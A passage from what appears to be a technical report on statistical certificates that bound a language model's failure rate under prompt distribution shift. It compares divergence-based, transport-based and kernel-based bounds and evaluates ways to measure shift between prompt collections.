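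More testing lowers the bound much less than it does without a shift. Under total variation, the bound cannot fall below r, however many prompts pass. The Hellinger bound cannot fall below ρ²(2 − ρ²), or 2.0% at this radius, because the set includes distributions in which 2.0% of prompts are entirely new. The KL bound approaches zero as p falls, but only logarithmically. The chi-square bound shrinks roughly with the square root of p, so testing ten times as many prompts without a failure reduces it by a factor of a little over three.

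### Equal radii are not equal shifts

A radius of 0.1 allows very different changes under different divergences, so the fact that chi-square gives the lowest bound in the table is not by itself a reason to use it. Three shifts from the earlier examples show the difference. In the first, a group that makes up a thousandth of P becomes twenty times as common. In the second, hard questions go from a third of the prompts to a half, and easy and medium questions share the rest equally. In the third, 5% of prompts are new.

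| Shift | Total variation | Chi-square | KL (nats) | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare group becomes 20 times as common | 0.019 | 0.36 | 0.041 | 0.078 |
| Hard questions rise from a third to a half | 0.167 | 0.125 | 0.059 | 0.12 |
| 5% of prompts are new | 0.05 | infinite | infinite | 0.16 |

Which shift is larger depends on the divergence. The change in the rare group is about a ninth the size of the change in hard questions by total variation, but almost three times as large by chi-square. Chi-square squares the density ratio's deviation from 1, so a high ratio adds a lot to the divergence even when the group is tiny.

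The chi-square set of radius 0.1 gives a bound of 1.1% partly because it leaves out the twentyfold increase in the rare group, which could raise the failure rate to 2%. If the tester made each set just large enough to include that shift, all four would give a bound of exactly 2%. When 5% of prompts are new, the total variation set gives a bound of 5.1%, the same as the direct calculation, while the Hellinger set that includes this shift gives 6.5%. The Hellinger bound is more conservative because a set of that size also contains worse distributions.

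The order of the bounds also depends on the starting failure rate. The formulas work with an upper bound from any source, including the PAC-Bayes certificates of Lamb and colleagues. Their lowest bound on a safety judge's error rate was 16.9%. Within a radius of 0.1, that bound would rise to 26.9% under total variation, 28.7% under Hellinger, 28.8% under chi-square and 35.5% under KL. Total variation gives the strongest bound here, although it gave by far the weakest at the same radius in the running example.

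### Losses with more than two values

A graded loss, such as a harm score between 0 and 1, does not divide the cases into two groups, so the adversary has to choose a separate weight for every prompt. There are too many possible prompts to list. Duality, a standard optimization technique, replaces the search over all those weights with a search over two numbers.

Suppose the adversary could exceed the radius by paying a price λ for each unit of divergence, and could break the rule that the weights average 1 by paying a price η. These looser rules can only help the adversary, so the result is an upper bound on the worst-case risk. They also separate the prompts from each other. For a prompt with loss ℓ, the adversary chooses w to maximise w · (ℓ − η) − λ · φ(w). The highest value is λ · φ*((ℓ − η)/λ), where φ*(t) is the maximum of ts − φ(s) over all s ≥ 0. Averaging over P and choosing the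 prices that give the lowest bound yields

R*(U) = inf { η + λr + E[λ · φ*((ℓ − η)/λ)] }, over λ ≥ 0 and all η,

where E is the average over P and "inf" (infimum) is the lowest value that the choices can approach. Kuhn and colleagues prove that this is an equality under mild conditions, so the looser rules cost nothing once the prices are right. For divergences that admit new prompts, the prices must also satisfy a constraint that accounts for the highest possible loss on those prompts. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) uses the same dual form to train language models for a worst-case distribution, rather than to certify them.

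For KL, η drops out, and the quantity to minimise is

λr + λ · ln E[e^(ℓ/λ)].

In the running example with a radius of 0.1 nats, λ = 1 gives a bound of 10.2%, and the best value, λ ≈ 0.27, gives 3.75%, as before. Every positive λ gives a valid bound, so a poor search for the best λ only loosens the certificate. The best λ also determines the worst distribution, in which each weight is proportional to e^(ℓ/λ). In this example, a failing case gets about 39 times the weight of a passing one.

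With graded losses, the tester must still allow for sampling error, because the formula uses an average over P and the log contains only a sample from P. The tester can, for example, fix λ and η in advance, which turns the expression into the average of a transformed loss, and then apply an ordinary confidence bound to that average.

Chi-square has a simpler bound, which comes from the covariance formula for drift, R(Q) = R(P) + Cov(w, f). A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the variance of w is the chi-square divergence. Therefore

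R(Q) ≤ R(P) + √(r · Var(f)),

where Var(f) is the variance of the failure probability from one prompt to the next. It is at most p(1 − p), and it reaches this value only when the model always fails on some prompts and never on the rest. A tester who can show that failures are spread out can therefore claim a better bound. If the model failed no more than 10% of the time on any prompt, the chi-square bound in the running example would fall from 1.1% to 0.41%. Showing this takes many responses per prompt, or a prompt-by-prompt method like BEAVER.

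### A certificate from the mean and the variance

Weber, Li and colleagues derived a similar bound for the Hellinger distance in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022). The bound needs only the mean and variance of the loss under P, so it applies to any model whose outputs a tester can score. Earlier certificates based on transport distances needed limits on how sharply a model's output can change with its input, which are intractable to compute for large neural networks.

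In their geometric proof, Weber and colleagues represent each distribution as an arrow whose entries are the square roots of its probabilities. The arrow has length 1 because the squares of its entries add up to 1. The inner product of two arrows is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For P and Q it is 1 − ρ², where ρ is their Hellinger distance, so the distance determines the angle between their arrows. The mean loss under P is also an inner product, between P's arrow and a copy of it in which each entry is multiplied by the loss on that prompt.

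The inner products among Q's arrow, P's arrow and the loss-weighted copy of P's arrow form a three-by-three table called a Gram matrix. Its determinant can't be negative, because it is the squared volume of the slanted box that the arrows span. The Hellinger distance and the mean and variance of the loss under P fix every entry but one, the inner product of Q's arrow with the loss-weighted copy. The determinant condition confines that entry to an interval. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then turns the lower end of the interval into a lower bound on the average loss under Q. Applying the same argument to one minus the loss gives an upper bound on that average.

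For a loss between 0 and 1 with mean μ and variance V, the result is

R(Q) ≤ μ + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) · √V + ρ²(2 − ρ²) · [1 − μ − V/(1 − μ)].

The bound holds for every Q within distance ρ, up to a maximum distance that depends on μ and V. For a pass/fail loss, V is μ(1 − μ), and the formula matches the angle formula above. When μ is 0.1%, the bound reaches 100% at the maximum distance of about 0.98. For a graded loss, a smaller variance lowers the bound, so if two models have the same average harm score, the one with more consistent scores gets the better guarantee.

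With a finite sample, Weber and colleagues replace the mean and variance with upper confidence bounds, using Hoeffding's inequality for the mean and a bound by Maurer and Pontil for the variance. They split the permitted error probability equally between the two. This method works for graded losses but gives loose certificates when failures are rare. For 3,000 prompts with no failures, the 95% confidence bounds are 2.5% for the mean and 5.0% for the standard deviation, so the certificate at a distance of 0.1 is 5.8%. Putting the Clopper-Pearson bound into the angle formula gives 3.0%. Weber and colleagues mention that an inequality designed for low variance might do better, but a pass/fail test doesn't need one because it can use Clopper-Pearson.

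They computed certificates at 99% confidence for image and text classifiers. They report the first non-vacuous certificate of this kind for ImageNet, an image dataset with a thousand kinds of object. For text, they certified a BERT model on 2,000 Yelp reviews and a DeBERTa model on 10,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Both are language models in a broad sense, but they choose from a short list of labels and do not write responses.

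To check the certificates, Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 random changes in the mix of classes for Yelp and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset. Some of these changes removed classes or added ones that the classifier had never seen. The measured errors stayed within the bounds, but there was a clear gap between the two. The team attributes this gap to the fact that random mixes are unlikely to include the worst one, and that the certificate also covers shifts other than changes in the class mix.

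The gap was much smaller in an experiment with coloured digits. In training, the digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red, so the classifier learned to rely on colour. The team then mixed in digits with the colours swapped. This moved probability almost entirely to images the classifier got wrong, as the worst-case adversary would. At a Hellinger distance of 0.1, only 2% of the digits have swapped colours. A deployed language model could face a similar shift if it has learned a shortcut that works on the tested prompts but fails on a small share of new ones.

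### Certificates for generated text

In *C-RAG*, Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024) applied this bound to retrieval-augmented text generation, in which a program looks up relevant texts and adds them to the prompt before the model responds. They tested Llama-2-7b on four tasks: writing email subject lines, making sentences from given concepts, turning data records into prose, and describing restaurants. For each prompt, the program could retrieve examples from more than six million documents.

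The loss was one minus ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that the response shares, in order, with a reference text. ROUGE-L measures similarity to one acceptable response, so a good response in different words can have a high loss. The method works with any loss between 0 and 1, including one that scores harm, but the experiments did not directly measure unsafe behaviour.

Kang and colleagues computed the Hellinger bound at 90% confidence from the mean and variance of the loss on a calibration sample, with allowances for sampling error. The bounds rose roughly linearly with the distance and remained informative up to about 0.2. They were not informative at larger distances, largely because they were already high with no shift. The unshifted bound for Llama-2-7b on email subject lines was 0.953 without retrieval and 0.836 with five retrieved examples, and two stronger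 models ended at 0.793 and 0.772. The pass/fail formula raises 0.836 to 0.93 at a distance of 0.1 and to 0.98 at 0.2. A graded loss usually varies less, which lowers these figures somewhat, but the allowances for sampling error raise them again.

The proof also makes the certificate weaker than it needs to be. Partway through, it bounds the average loss under Q. It then introduces a hypothetical sample from Q, adds an allowance for the error in that sample, and infers the average loss from it with a further allowance. Stopping at the earlier bound would give a stronger certificate with at least the same confidence. The proof bounds only the average loss, so a large minority of responses could be much worse. The theorem's notation is easy to misread as a guarantee that 90% of individual responses have a loss below the bound.

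To test the certificate under shift, Kang and colleagues gave the test examples random weights, calculated the Hellinger distance from the original weights, and found that the weighted losses stayed below the bound. But random weights usually have almost no covariance with the losses, so they barely change the average loss. This makes the experiment an easy test of a worst-case guarantee, though it could have exposed a serious error in the bound. A harder test would give more weight to the examples with the highest losses, or use prompts from a different group of users.

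They also prove that retrieval lowers the certified loss with high probability, even under a bounded shift. In the proof, they treat the model as a single attention layer and each retrieved example as one token, so the result could explain the measured improvement but doesn't guarantee it for Llama-2.

A more recent application, *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), uses total variation to control errors in language models that may decline to answer. The method sets a threshold on a score so that wrong answers below the threshold are rare. If their expected rate is at most α on the original problems, it is at most α plus the total variation distance on shifted ones. With α at 5% and a distance of 0.1, the limit becomes 15%. The paper also shows that the tester can measure the distance between the two distributions of problems, as long as the procedures for generating and checking answers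 stay the same, because the responses then cannot increase the distance.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* also gives a sharper version, which replaces total variation with the largest increase, at any threshold, in the rate of wrong answers scoring below that threshold. This increase can be close to zero even when the problems have changed almost completely, as long as the model makes no more low-scoring mistakes on the new ones. But measuring it requires checked answers from the shifted distribution, whereas total variation depends only on the problems.

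The same arithmetic applies to conformal prediction, which produces sets of possible answers that contain the true answer at a chosen rate. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a study of safe planning, shows that if a set contains the true answer with probability β before a shift, it still does so with probability at least β − r after any shift within a total-variation radius of r. To guarantee 90% coverage within a radius of 0.05, a developer must therefore calibrate for 95%. With a radius of 0.1, the same guarantee would require sets that always contain the true answer before the shift.

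Unlike a Clopper-Pearson bound, the guarantee in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* limits the expected error rate, averaged over all the calibration samples a developer might have drawn. The threshold from one particular sample can therefore produce an error rate above the limit, even with no shift. A developer who needs 95% confidence about the one system they are about to release has to bound that system's failure rate first and then add the allowance for shift.

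## What if prompts with nearly the same meaning count as near?

Suppose a developer tests a support chatbot on "How do I reset my password?" but users type "How can I reset my password?" If the test could never have produced the users' wording, the KL and chi-square divergences of the users' prompts from the test prompts are infinite, just as they would be if users had asked how to build a bomb. In *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, Blanchet and Murthy (2016) raise the same objection to KL in insurance and queueing, where two probability models can produce practically the same samples and still have an infinite divergence. Blanchet and Murthy instead measure the distance between two distributions by how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other.

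### The cost of turning one set of prompts into another

Someone first has to choose a cost c(x, y) for changing prompt x into prompt y, which is zero only if the two are identical. A transport plan π(x, y) specifies how much probability moves from each x to each y, so that P becomes Q. The Wasserstein distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

W(P, Q) = min Σ π(x, y) · c(x, y), over all plans π that turn P into Q.

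In this example, the prompts "How do I reset my password?" and "How can I reset my password?" are 0.1 apart, and each is 1 away from "Write a poem about rain". Under P, 80% of prompts are the "How do I" question and 20% are the poem request. If everyone who asks about passwords switches to "How can I", the optimal plan moves 80% of the probability a distance of 0.1, so the transport distance is 0.08. If they all ask for the poem instead, the transport distance is 0.8. Total variation is 0.8 in both cases, because it is the transport distance when any two different prompts are 1 apart. If the two shifts are mixed, giving 70% "How can I" and 30% poem requests, the transport distance is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.17.

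To turn this distance into a bound, we need an assumption that connects new prompts to tested ones. Suppose the failure probability f changes by at most L per unit of cost, so that f(y) − f(x) never exceeds L · c(x, y). Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz, with constant L. Each bit of probability that moves from x to y changes the failure rate in proportion to f(y) − f(x), so

R(Q) − R(P) = Σ π(x, y) · (f(y) − f(x)) ≤ L · Σ π(x, y) · c(x, y).

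Under the cheapest plan, the last sum is the Wasserstein distance. Every Q within a radius r of P therefore satisfies

R(Q) ≤ R(P) + L · r.

In the running example, where R(P) is at most 0.1%, a radius of 0.08 gives a bound of 0.9% if L is 0.1 and 8.1% if L is 1. Both bounds are finite even though 80% of the prompts may be new. When the cost is a proper distance, the inequality can't be tightened without a stronger assumption, because the average of some function with constant L changes by L times the Wasserstein distance. This follows from the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, which *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (2025) uses in a method for aligning language models.

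### Nobody knows L for a chatbot

A model that responds without randomness either fails on a prompt or doesn't, so f is always 0 or 1. If a prompt that always fails is at a distance of 0.01 from one that never fails, L is at least 100, and the bound reaches 100% at a radius of 0.01. Random sampling makes f smoother, but it doesn't guarantee any particular L.

Blanchet and Murthy's theory also handles jumps without using L. Suppose for simplicity that every prompt either always fails or always passes. The worst-case adversary can move prompts a distance of at most r on average across all prompts. It moves passing prompts to the nearest failing ones, starting with the shortest moves. The worst-case failure rate is then the share of tested prompts that either fail or lie within some cutoff distance of a failure, where r determines the cutoff. If every passing prompt is at least a distance t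 from the nearest failure, the worst-case rate is at most p + r/t. With r = 0.01 and t = 0.05, the 0.1% bound becomes 20.1%.

The value of t is hard to establish because it depends on failing prompts nobody has found. A clean sample of 3,000 contains no failure from which to measure a distance. A red team can search for failing variants, but each one it finds gives only an upper bound on t, and the certificate needs a lower bound. The adversary can also choose variants that users are unlikely to type, so a strange string of characters close to an ordinary question counts against the model as much as a common typo.

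One could try to derive L from the model's weights. The usual method bounds how much each layer can magnify a change in its input, then combines the bounds, multiplying them for consecutive layers. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, so that this calculation gives a finite answer. They had to modify standard self-attention, which combines information from different tokens, because it has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Their 145-million-parameter model with a constant below 10 reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. When they let the constant grow enough to match the ordinary model's accuracy, its upper bound rose to 10^264.

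That number mostly reflects the method of calculation, because the bound assumes that every layer magnifies a change as much as it can. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal activation in the model with the astronomical bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from its worst case. A certificate can't rely on this, though, unless someone proves that it also holds for the inputs the model will receive in deployment. Their constants also describe the network's output scores, so a tester would still have to work out how those scores relate to the probability that a whole response fails.

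Measurements of typical sensitivity look much better. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) reports that when next-token probabilities were slightly disturbed, a score based on the likelihood of the continuation changed by about 0.04 per unit of disturbance on a simple fit. The ratio of score change to disturbance was at most 1.5 in 95% of cases, but an adversary would look for the other 5%. The paper also warns that this smoothness may not hold for discontinuous scores, which include any pass/fail judgement.

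### A guarantee for random rewording

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, avoid the worst case by assuming that the changes to a prompt are random. Their certificate limits how far an internal output of the model, such as the score for one answer, moves when the prompt changes. One version uses a Lipschitz constant. The other replaces it with the variance V of the change:

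allowance = C + √(V · m / φ).

Here m is the number of prompts that the guarantee must cover at once, φ is the permitted error probability, and C is the largest average shift that rewording causes on any of those prompts. The square root comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which is loose because it holds for any distribution with a finite variance. At 95% confidence, it allows 4.5 standard deviations for a single prompt and about 45 for a hundred prompts.

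The term C turned out to matter, because in many cases the average score over the altered prompts differed from the score on the original. This suggests a simple correction, subtracting a constant from the score. Zhou and colleagues tested it on Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B, using 200 examples per task and 200 variants of each example, with different formatting, keyboard typos or invisible characters. They kept only tasks on which the variants had lowered performance by more than one percentage point, so the experiments don't show how often rewording does harm. The certificates cover one output score and the kind of random variation that the tester assumed. They don't cover users who reword a request because the model refused it, since those changes aren't random.

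Evidence also suggests that safety is more sensitive to wording than usefulness is. *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) reports that once a model can work with transformed prompts, it keeps most of its ability to do the task, while its safety failures rise more sharply. A value of L estimated from benchmark accuracy could therefore be much too low for a safety certificate.

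### Edits or embeddings?

The bound also depends on how the tester measures the distance between prompts. A common choice is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. It needs no model, and anyone can check it. But it ignores meaning. "Is this mushroom safe to eat?" is only two insertions from "Is this mushroom unsafe to eat?", although "yes" may be the right answer to one and a dangerous answer to the other. "Can I eat this mushroom?" means nearly the same as the first question but is more than ten edits away from it.

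With edit distance, L = 1 is always valid, because any two different prompts are at least 1 apart and their failure probabilities can't differ by more than 1. But the resulting bound is no tighter than the one from total variation, because the same minimum distance makes the Wasserstein distance at least as large as total variation. To do better, the tester would have to prove that no single edit raises the failure probability by more than, say, 10 percentage points, and adding "un" to one word could refute that.

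Such proofs exist for small classifiers. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) bounded how much each layer of a convolutional text classifier can magnify an edit, and trained classifiers to keep the bound for the whole network at 1. Dividing the classifier's lead for its chosen label by this bound gives a number of edits that provably cannot change the label. On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the classifier was right and provably stayed right after any single edit for 38.80% of the articles, and after any two edits for 13.93%. A four-topic classifier is a far easier case than a chatbot, and an ordinary paraphrase takes more than two edits.

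Embedding distance, usually one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, puts many paraphrases close together. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses it as a transport cost between responses. However, embedding distance often handles negation badly. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) tests negation with sets of three sentences, in which the first should be much closer in meaning to the second than to the third, and most general-purpose embeddings fail. An embedding can still contain the negation. In a model that matches images with text, *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" moved the text's embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction. Plain cosine distance treats that direction like any other, but a cost that gave it extra weight could keep opposites apart.

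Some systems do have a known L for embeddings. *How Much Data Is Enough?* (2025) shows this for classifiers that compare an image's embedding with that of each possible label. Their scores are linear in the label's embedding, so L follows from one scaling factor. The same reasoning would work for a simple safety filter that takes only a prompt's embedding as input, but not for the model that writes the response.

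A tester can limit edits and embedding distance together. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) derives the worst-case probability of an event under several transport costs at once, each with its own budget. The paper is about mathematical models of random paths, but its theorem is general enough to cover this case.

### Small moves for most prompts, any move for a few

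The Wasserstein distance averages how far prompts move, so a radius of 0.01 allows every prompt to move by 0.01 or one prompt in a hundred to move by 1. Real shifts often combine light rewording of most prompts with a few entirely new requests. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) limits these separately, with two parameters that we can call ε and δ. A distribution belongs to the Lévy-Prokhorov set if some transport plan moves at most a share δ of the probability farther than ε. Equivalently, the adversary may move every prompt by up to ε and then replace a share δ of them with anything. The set reduces to the total variation set when ε is zero, and when δ is zero no prompt may move farther than ε.

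The set becomes useful when each case has a graded score. Suppose a judge scores responses for harm from 0 to 1, and a response fails if its score is above a threshold q. If the score changes by at most k per unit of distance, then a shift with parameters ε and δ in the prompts becomes a shift with parameters kε and δ in the scores. This replaces a problem about texts with a problem about positions on a line, and the worst case there is simple. The adversary raises every score by kε and sends a share δ to the top, so

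worst-case failure rate = P(score > q − kε) + δ,

up to a maximum of 100%. The tester counts the cases that come within kε of failing, computes the usual upper bound and adds δ.

With a threshold of 0.5, kε = 0.1 and δ = 1%, the bound is 0.1% + 1% = 1.1% if none of the 3,000 responses in the running example scores above 0.4. If 30 of them score between 0.4 and 0.5 and the rest score lower, the bound is about 2.4%. An ordinary certificate would be the same in both cases, since neither sample contains a failure. This bound accounts for near misses, which make a sample weaker evidence of safety after a shift.

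Aolaritei and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers, using conformal prediction sets with a target coverage of 90%. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet, they added random noise to every pixel to represent the small movement and changed up to 5% of the labels to represent the arbitrary one. Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the shift grew, while their Lévy-Prokhorov method and a chi-square method both kept the coverage valid. The two methods' prediction sets were about equally large on ImageNet, but the Lévy-Prokhorov sets were significantly smaller on MNIST, even though the chi-square method's radius was tuned separately for every shift.

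The team considered estimating k from the data, but the resulting constant was too large to be useful, so they set k to 2 by hand. This worked for every shift they simulated. However, the proof requires a true upper bound on k, so the coverage with k = 2 is not proven.

In a more realistic test, a classifier had to recognise animals in photographs from iWildCam, a collection taken by automatic cameras, at locations it had not seen. The team tried a grid of values for ε and δ, and the best combinations reached 90% coverage with about 7 of the 182 labels in each prediction set. The team needed labelled photographs from the new locations to find those combinations, so the result shows that a set of this shape can describe a natural shift, but not that a tester could have picked the right parameters beforehand.

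For a language model, the most practical route may be to define the set directly on the scores. A tester could reword the tested prompts, run the model again, and measure how often the harm score rises by more than 0.1. This would give a statistical bound on δ for that method of rewording, with no need for k. The guarantee would apply to a random paraphraser, much like Zhou and colleagues' certificates. Any changes outside that paraphraser's range would have to be covered by an additional share of arbitrary changes.

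### A kernel instead of a transport plan

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) also uses similarity between texts but requires no transport plan. It starts from a kernel, a function that gives a high value to similar texts. Each kernel has an associated class of smooth functions and a measure of their size, called the norm. The MMD between P and Q is the largest difference between a function's average under P and its average under Q, taken over all functions in the class with norm at most 1. If the failure probability belongs to the class and its norm is at most B, then R(Q) ≤ R(P) + B · r for every Q within an MMD of r from P. Staib and Jegelka (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods*, show that training against such a set of distributions is roughly equivalent to penalising the norm of the learned function.

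The advantage of MMD is that the error in estimating a distribution from n samples shrinks like 1/√n, as *Distributionally Robust Optimal and Safe Control of Stochastic Systems* (2023) notes. For 3,000 prompts, that is on the order of 0.02. The Wasserstein error shrinks much more slowly when embeddings have many dimensions. But B is no easier to find than L, and if the kernel is smooth, a failure probability that jumps may not belong to the class.

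### Transport distances around language models

Recent work uses transport distances to evaluate language models, but it doesn't certify how often a model fails on nearby prompts. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) estimates the quality of a new model from human ratings of an older model's responses. Ordinary reweighting fails here because the probability of a long response is a product of many token probabilities, so density ratios are usually close to zero. OTROPE instead embeds each prompt together with its response and weights the rated responses to bring them as close as possible, in Wasserstein distance, to the new model's responses. It then uses the weighted human ratings to correct an automatic judge. Its estimate has no worst-case guarantee, and the prompt distribution stays the same.

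Other researchers use transport sets for training. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a version of preference training in which each example consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and an adversary may replace it with a nearby example. The choice of transport cost determines which shifts the training protects against. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) places the set around the reward function rather than the prompts, to allow for errors in what the model has learned about human preferences. Even work that starts from the problem of rewording sometimes uses f-divergence sets. Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, uses them to search for instructions that hold up under shift, and Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust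 Token Optimization in RLHF*, apply them to segments of responses.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, come closest to a theorem about prompts. They study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Every task in their theory is a linear regression: the prompt contains N pairs of inputs and outputs, and the model has to predict the output for a new input. The tasks follow a Gaussian distribution, and the ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball of radius r around it. The model is a single layer of attention without the usual softmax step, which is simple enough that training makes it equivalent to ridge regression, a standard statistical method. The bound on the worst-case error is

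error without a shift + C₁ · r · √(d/m) + C₂ · r²/√N + a term of order 1/N,

where d is the number of regression coefficients, m is the size of each attention head, and C₁ and C₂ don't depend on r, m or N. It follows that the radius the model can tolerate grows with √m, and that the number of extra examples needed to offset a shift grows with r².

The title's claim depends on the factor √(d/m), which the proof introduces as a scaling assumption. The Lipschitz constant the team derives for the predictor itself does not contain m. They checked the derivations in the proof assistant Lean, taking Wasserstein duality and Gaussian concentration as axioms, but a formal check cannot show that real models satisfy the assumptions. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) also derives Wasserstein bounds for shifts between tasks. It assumes a Lipschitz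 loss, such as absolute error, so its bounds do not cover a sharp pass/fail threshold.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 real models with up to 7 billion parameters by mislabelling some of the examples in the prompt. They recorded the largest share of wrong labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%, and they acknowledge that this is not a Wasserstein shift. With eight examples, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters tolerated 44%, 51%, 59% and 47% wrong labels on a safety classification task. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models have the same head size and number of layers, so the theory doesn't explain why the larger one did worse. A model that stays above 70% accuracy when 59% of its examples are mislabelled must also be using what it learned about the task in training, which the theory of learning from examples leaves out.

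## Which differences between sets of prompts matter, and can they be measured?

A radius is only useful if a tester can compare it with a real change in the prompts. The tester therefore needs a divergence that can be computed from two collections of text, one from the test and one from deployment. It should increase when the prompts change in ways that alter the model's behaviour, but not when they are harmlessly reworded. It should also be possible to estimate from a few thousand prompts, and there must be a formula that converts its value into a bound on the failure rate. Each of the usual approaches fails at least one of these requirements.

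| Approach | Registers changes that alter behaviour? | Ignores harmless rewording? | Can a tester estimate it? | Gives a bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL on raw text | Yes | No | No, because most prompts occur only once | Yes, for an assumed radius |
| Divergences on embeddings | Only if the embeddings change | Largely | Roughly, after clustering | Only if failure depends on the embedding alone |
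| Transport distances | Depends on the cost | Yes, with a suitable cost | Slowly, in many dimensions | Only with a known L |
| Topic shares | Only between topics | Yes | Yes | Only if the mix within each topic stays the same |

Two samples of 3,000 long prompts may have no prompt in common even if both come from the same distribution P, and a KL estimate based on counts is then infinite. Topic shares are much easier to estimate. If a topic makes up 10% of traffic, a sample of 3,000 prompts gives its share to within about one percentage point. But topic shares don't show changes within a topic, such as when questions about medicines switch from doses for adults to doses for infants.

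### Scores that rank shifts

The MAUVE scores reported earlier for WildChat come from a method that Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) originally developed to measure how far machine-written text is from human writing. A language model turns every text in the two collections being compared into an embedding. A clustering algorithm then sorts all the embeddings into k groups, 500 by default, so each collection becomes a histogram over the same groups.

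The KL divergence between the two histograms is infinite if some group contains texts from only one collection. MAUVE avoids this by comparing each histogram with a mixture of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the pair of numbers

exp(−c · KL(P, R)) and exp(−c · KL(Q, R))

traces a curve, and the MAUVE score is the area under it. Identical histograms score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as they overlap less. The constant c is a free choice that changes the score but not the order in which it ranks collections. The number of clusters also hardly affects the order: rankings with 100 to 5,000 clusters had a correlation of at least 0.99 with those from 500. A score of 0.54 therefore has meaning only next to other scores from the same set-up.

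In *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) investigated what the clusters capture by comparing 2,500 human-written web texts with another 2,500 that they had altered. Deleting every "a", "an" and "the" made almost no difference to the measured divergence. By every cluster-based divergence they tried, the text without articles was closer to human writing than the output of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Cutting the texts to a third of their length had a larger effect.

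When comparing prompts, ignoring missing articles is an advantage, since users who drop them are usually asking for the same thing. More worryingly, Pimentel and colleagues found that clusters learned from general web text were informative about a text's sentiment but poor at identifying its topic or author. Clusters learned from collections that varied in topic or author did better at this. A new topic that makes up a small share of traffic could easily end up in the same clusters as old ones.

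Seegmiller and Preum's LENS fine-tunes a language model on prompts from P and uses perplexity to measure how improbable prompts from Q are under that model. The average negative log-probability of a new prompt is the sum of the entropy of Q, which measures how varied the new prompts are, and the KL divergence of Q from the model's distribution. If users start to send more repetitive prompts, the entropy falls and can offset a rise in the KL divergence.

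Something like this may have happened in LENS. The perplexity score was lower between different user groups (0.0075) than between random samples of the same prompts (0.0086), even though models trained on another user group lost 87% of their comparisons. Perplexity as the study defines it can't be below 1, so these scores must be on another scale and only their order is informative. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the models were pretrained on so much text that hardly any prompt had high perplexity. Repetitive templates from heavy users are another possible cause.

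Perplexity is also easy to game. Pillutla and colleagues generated meaningless texts by starting with random tokens and choosing the rest to bring the overall perplexity as close as possible to that of human writing. The perplexity of these texts differed from that of human writing by 0.05, compared with 1.54 for the best ordinary output of GPT-2 XL. MAUVE, which is higher for text closer to human writing, was 0.06 for the meaningless texts and 0.94 for the ordinary output.

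The delta score comes from Seegmiller and Preum (2023), in *Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings*. A text's depth is 2 minus its average distance from the texts in P, so typical texts have a higher depth than outliers. The delta score is the probability that a random text from Q is at least as deep within P as a random text from P. It is 0.5 if the two distributions are the same, and lower if texts from Q tend to be outliers. Estimates from 500 texts per collection were stable, with a standard deviation of 0.009 in a comparison where the true score was 0.412.

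With cosine distance, which the paper mainly uses, the depth of a text reduces to a single number:

depth(x) = 1 + u(x) · m,

where u(x) is the embedding of x scaled to length 1, and m is the average of the scaled embeddings in P. The score therefore registers movement along the direction of m and nothing else. If users switch from tax questions to medical questions and the two kinds have the same component along m, the score stays at 0.5. It can also stay there if some prompts become more typical while others become less so.

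### From a ranking to a radius

These scores may still be useful for deciding which shifts to investigate first. A score can serve as the radius in a certificate only if a formula connects it to the failure rate. The delta score has no such formula, because it can be 0.5 for two distributions with no prompt in common. MAUVE is closer to having one. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows that two other summaries of the same kind of curve are f-divergences. One uses only the midpoint, λ = ½, and equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the average of KL(P, R) and KL(Q, R), where R is an equal mixture of P and Q.

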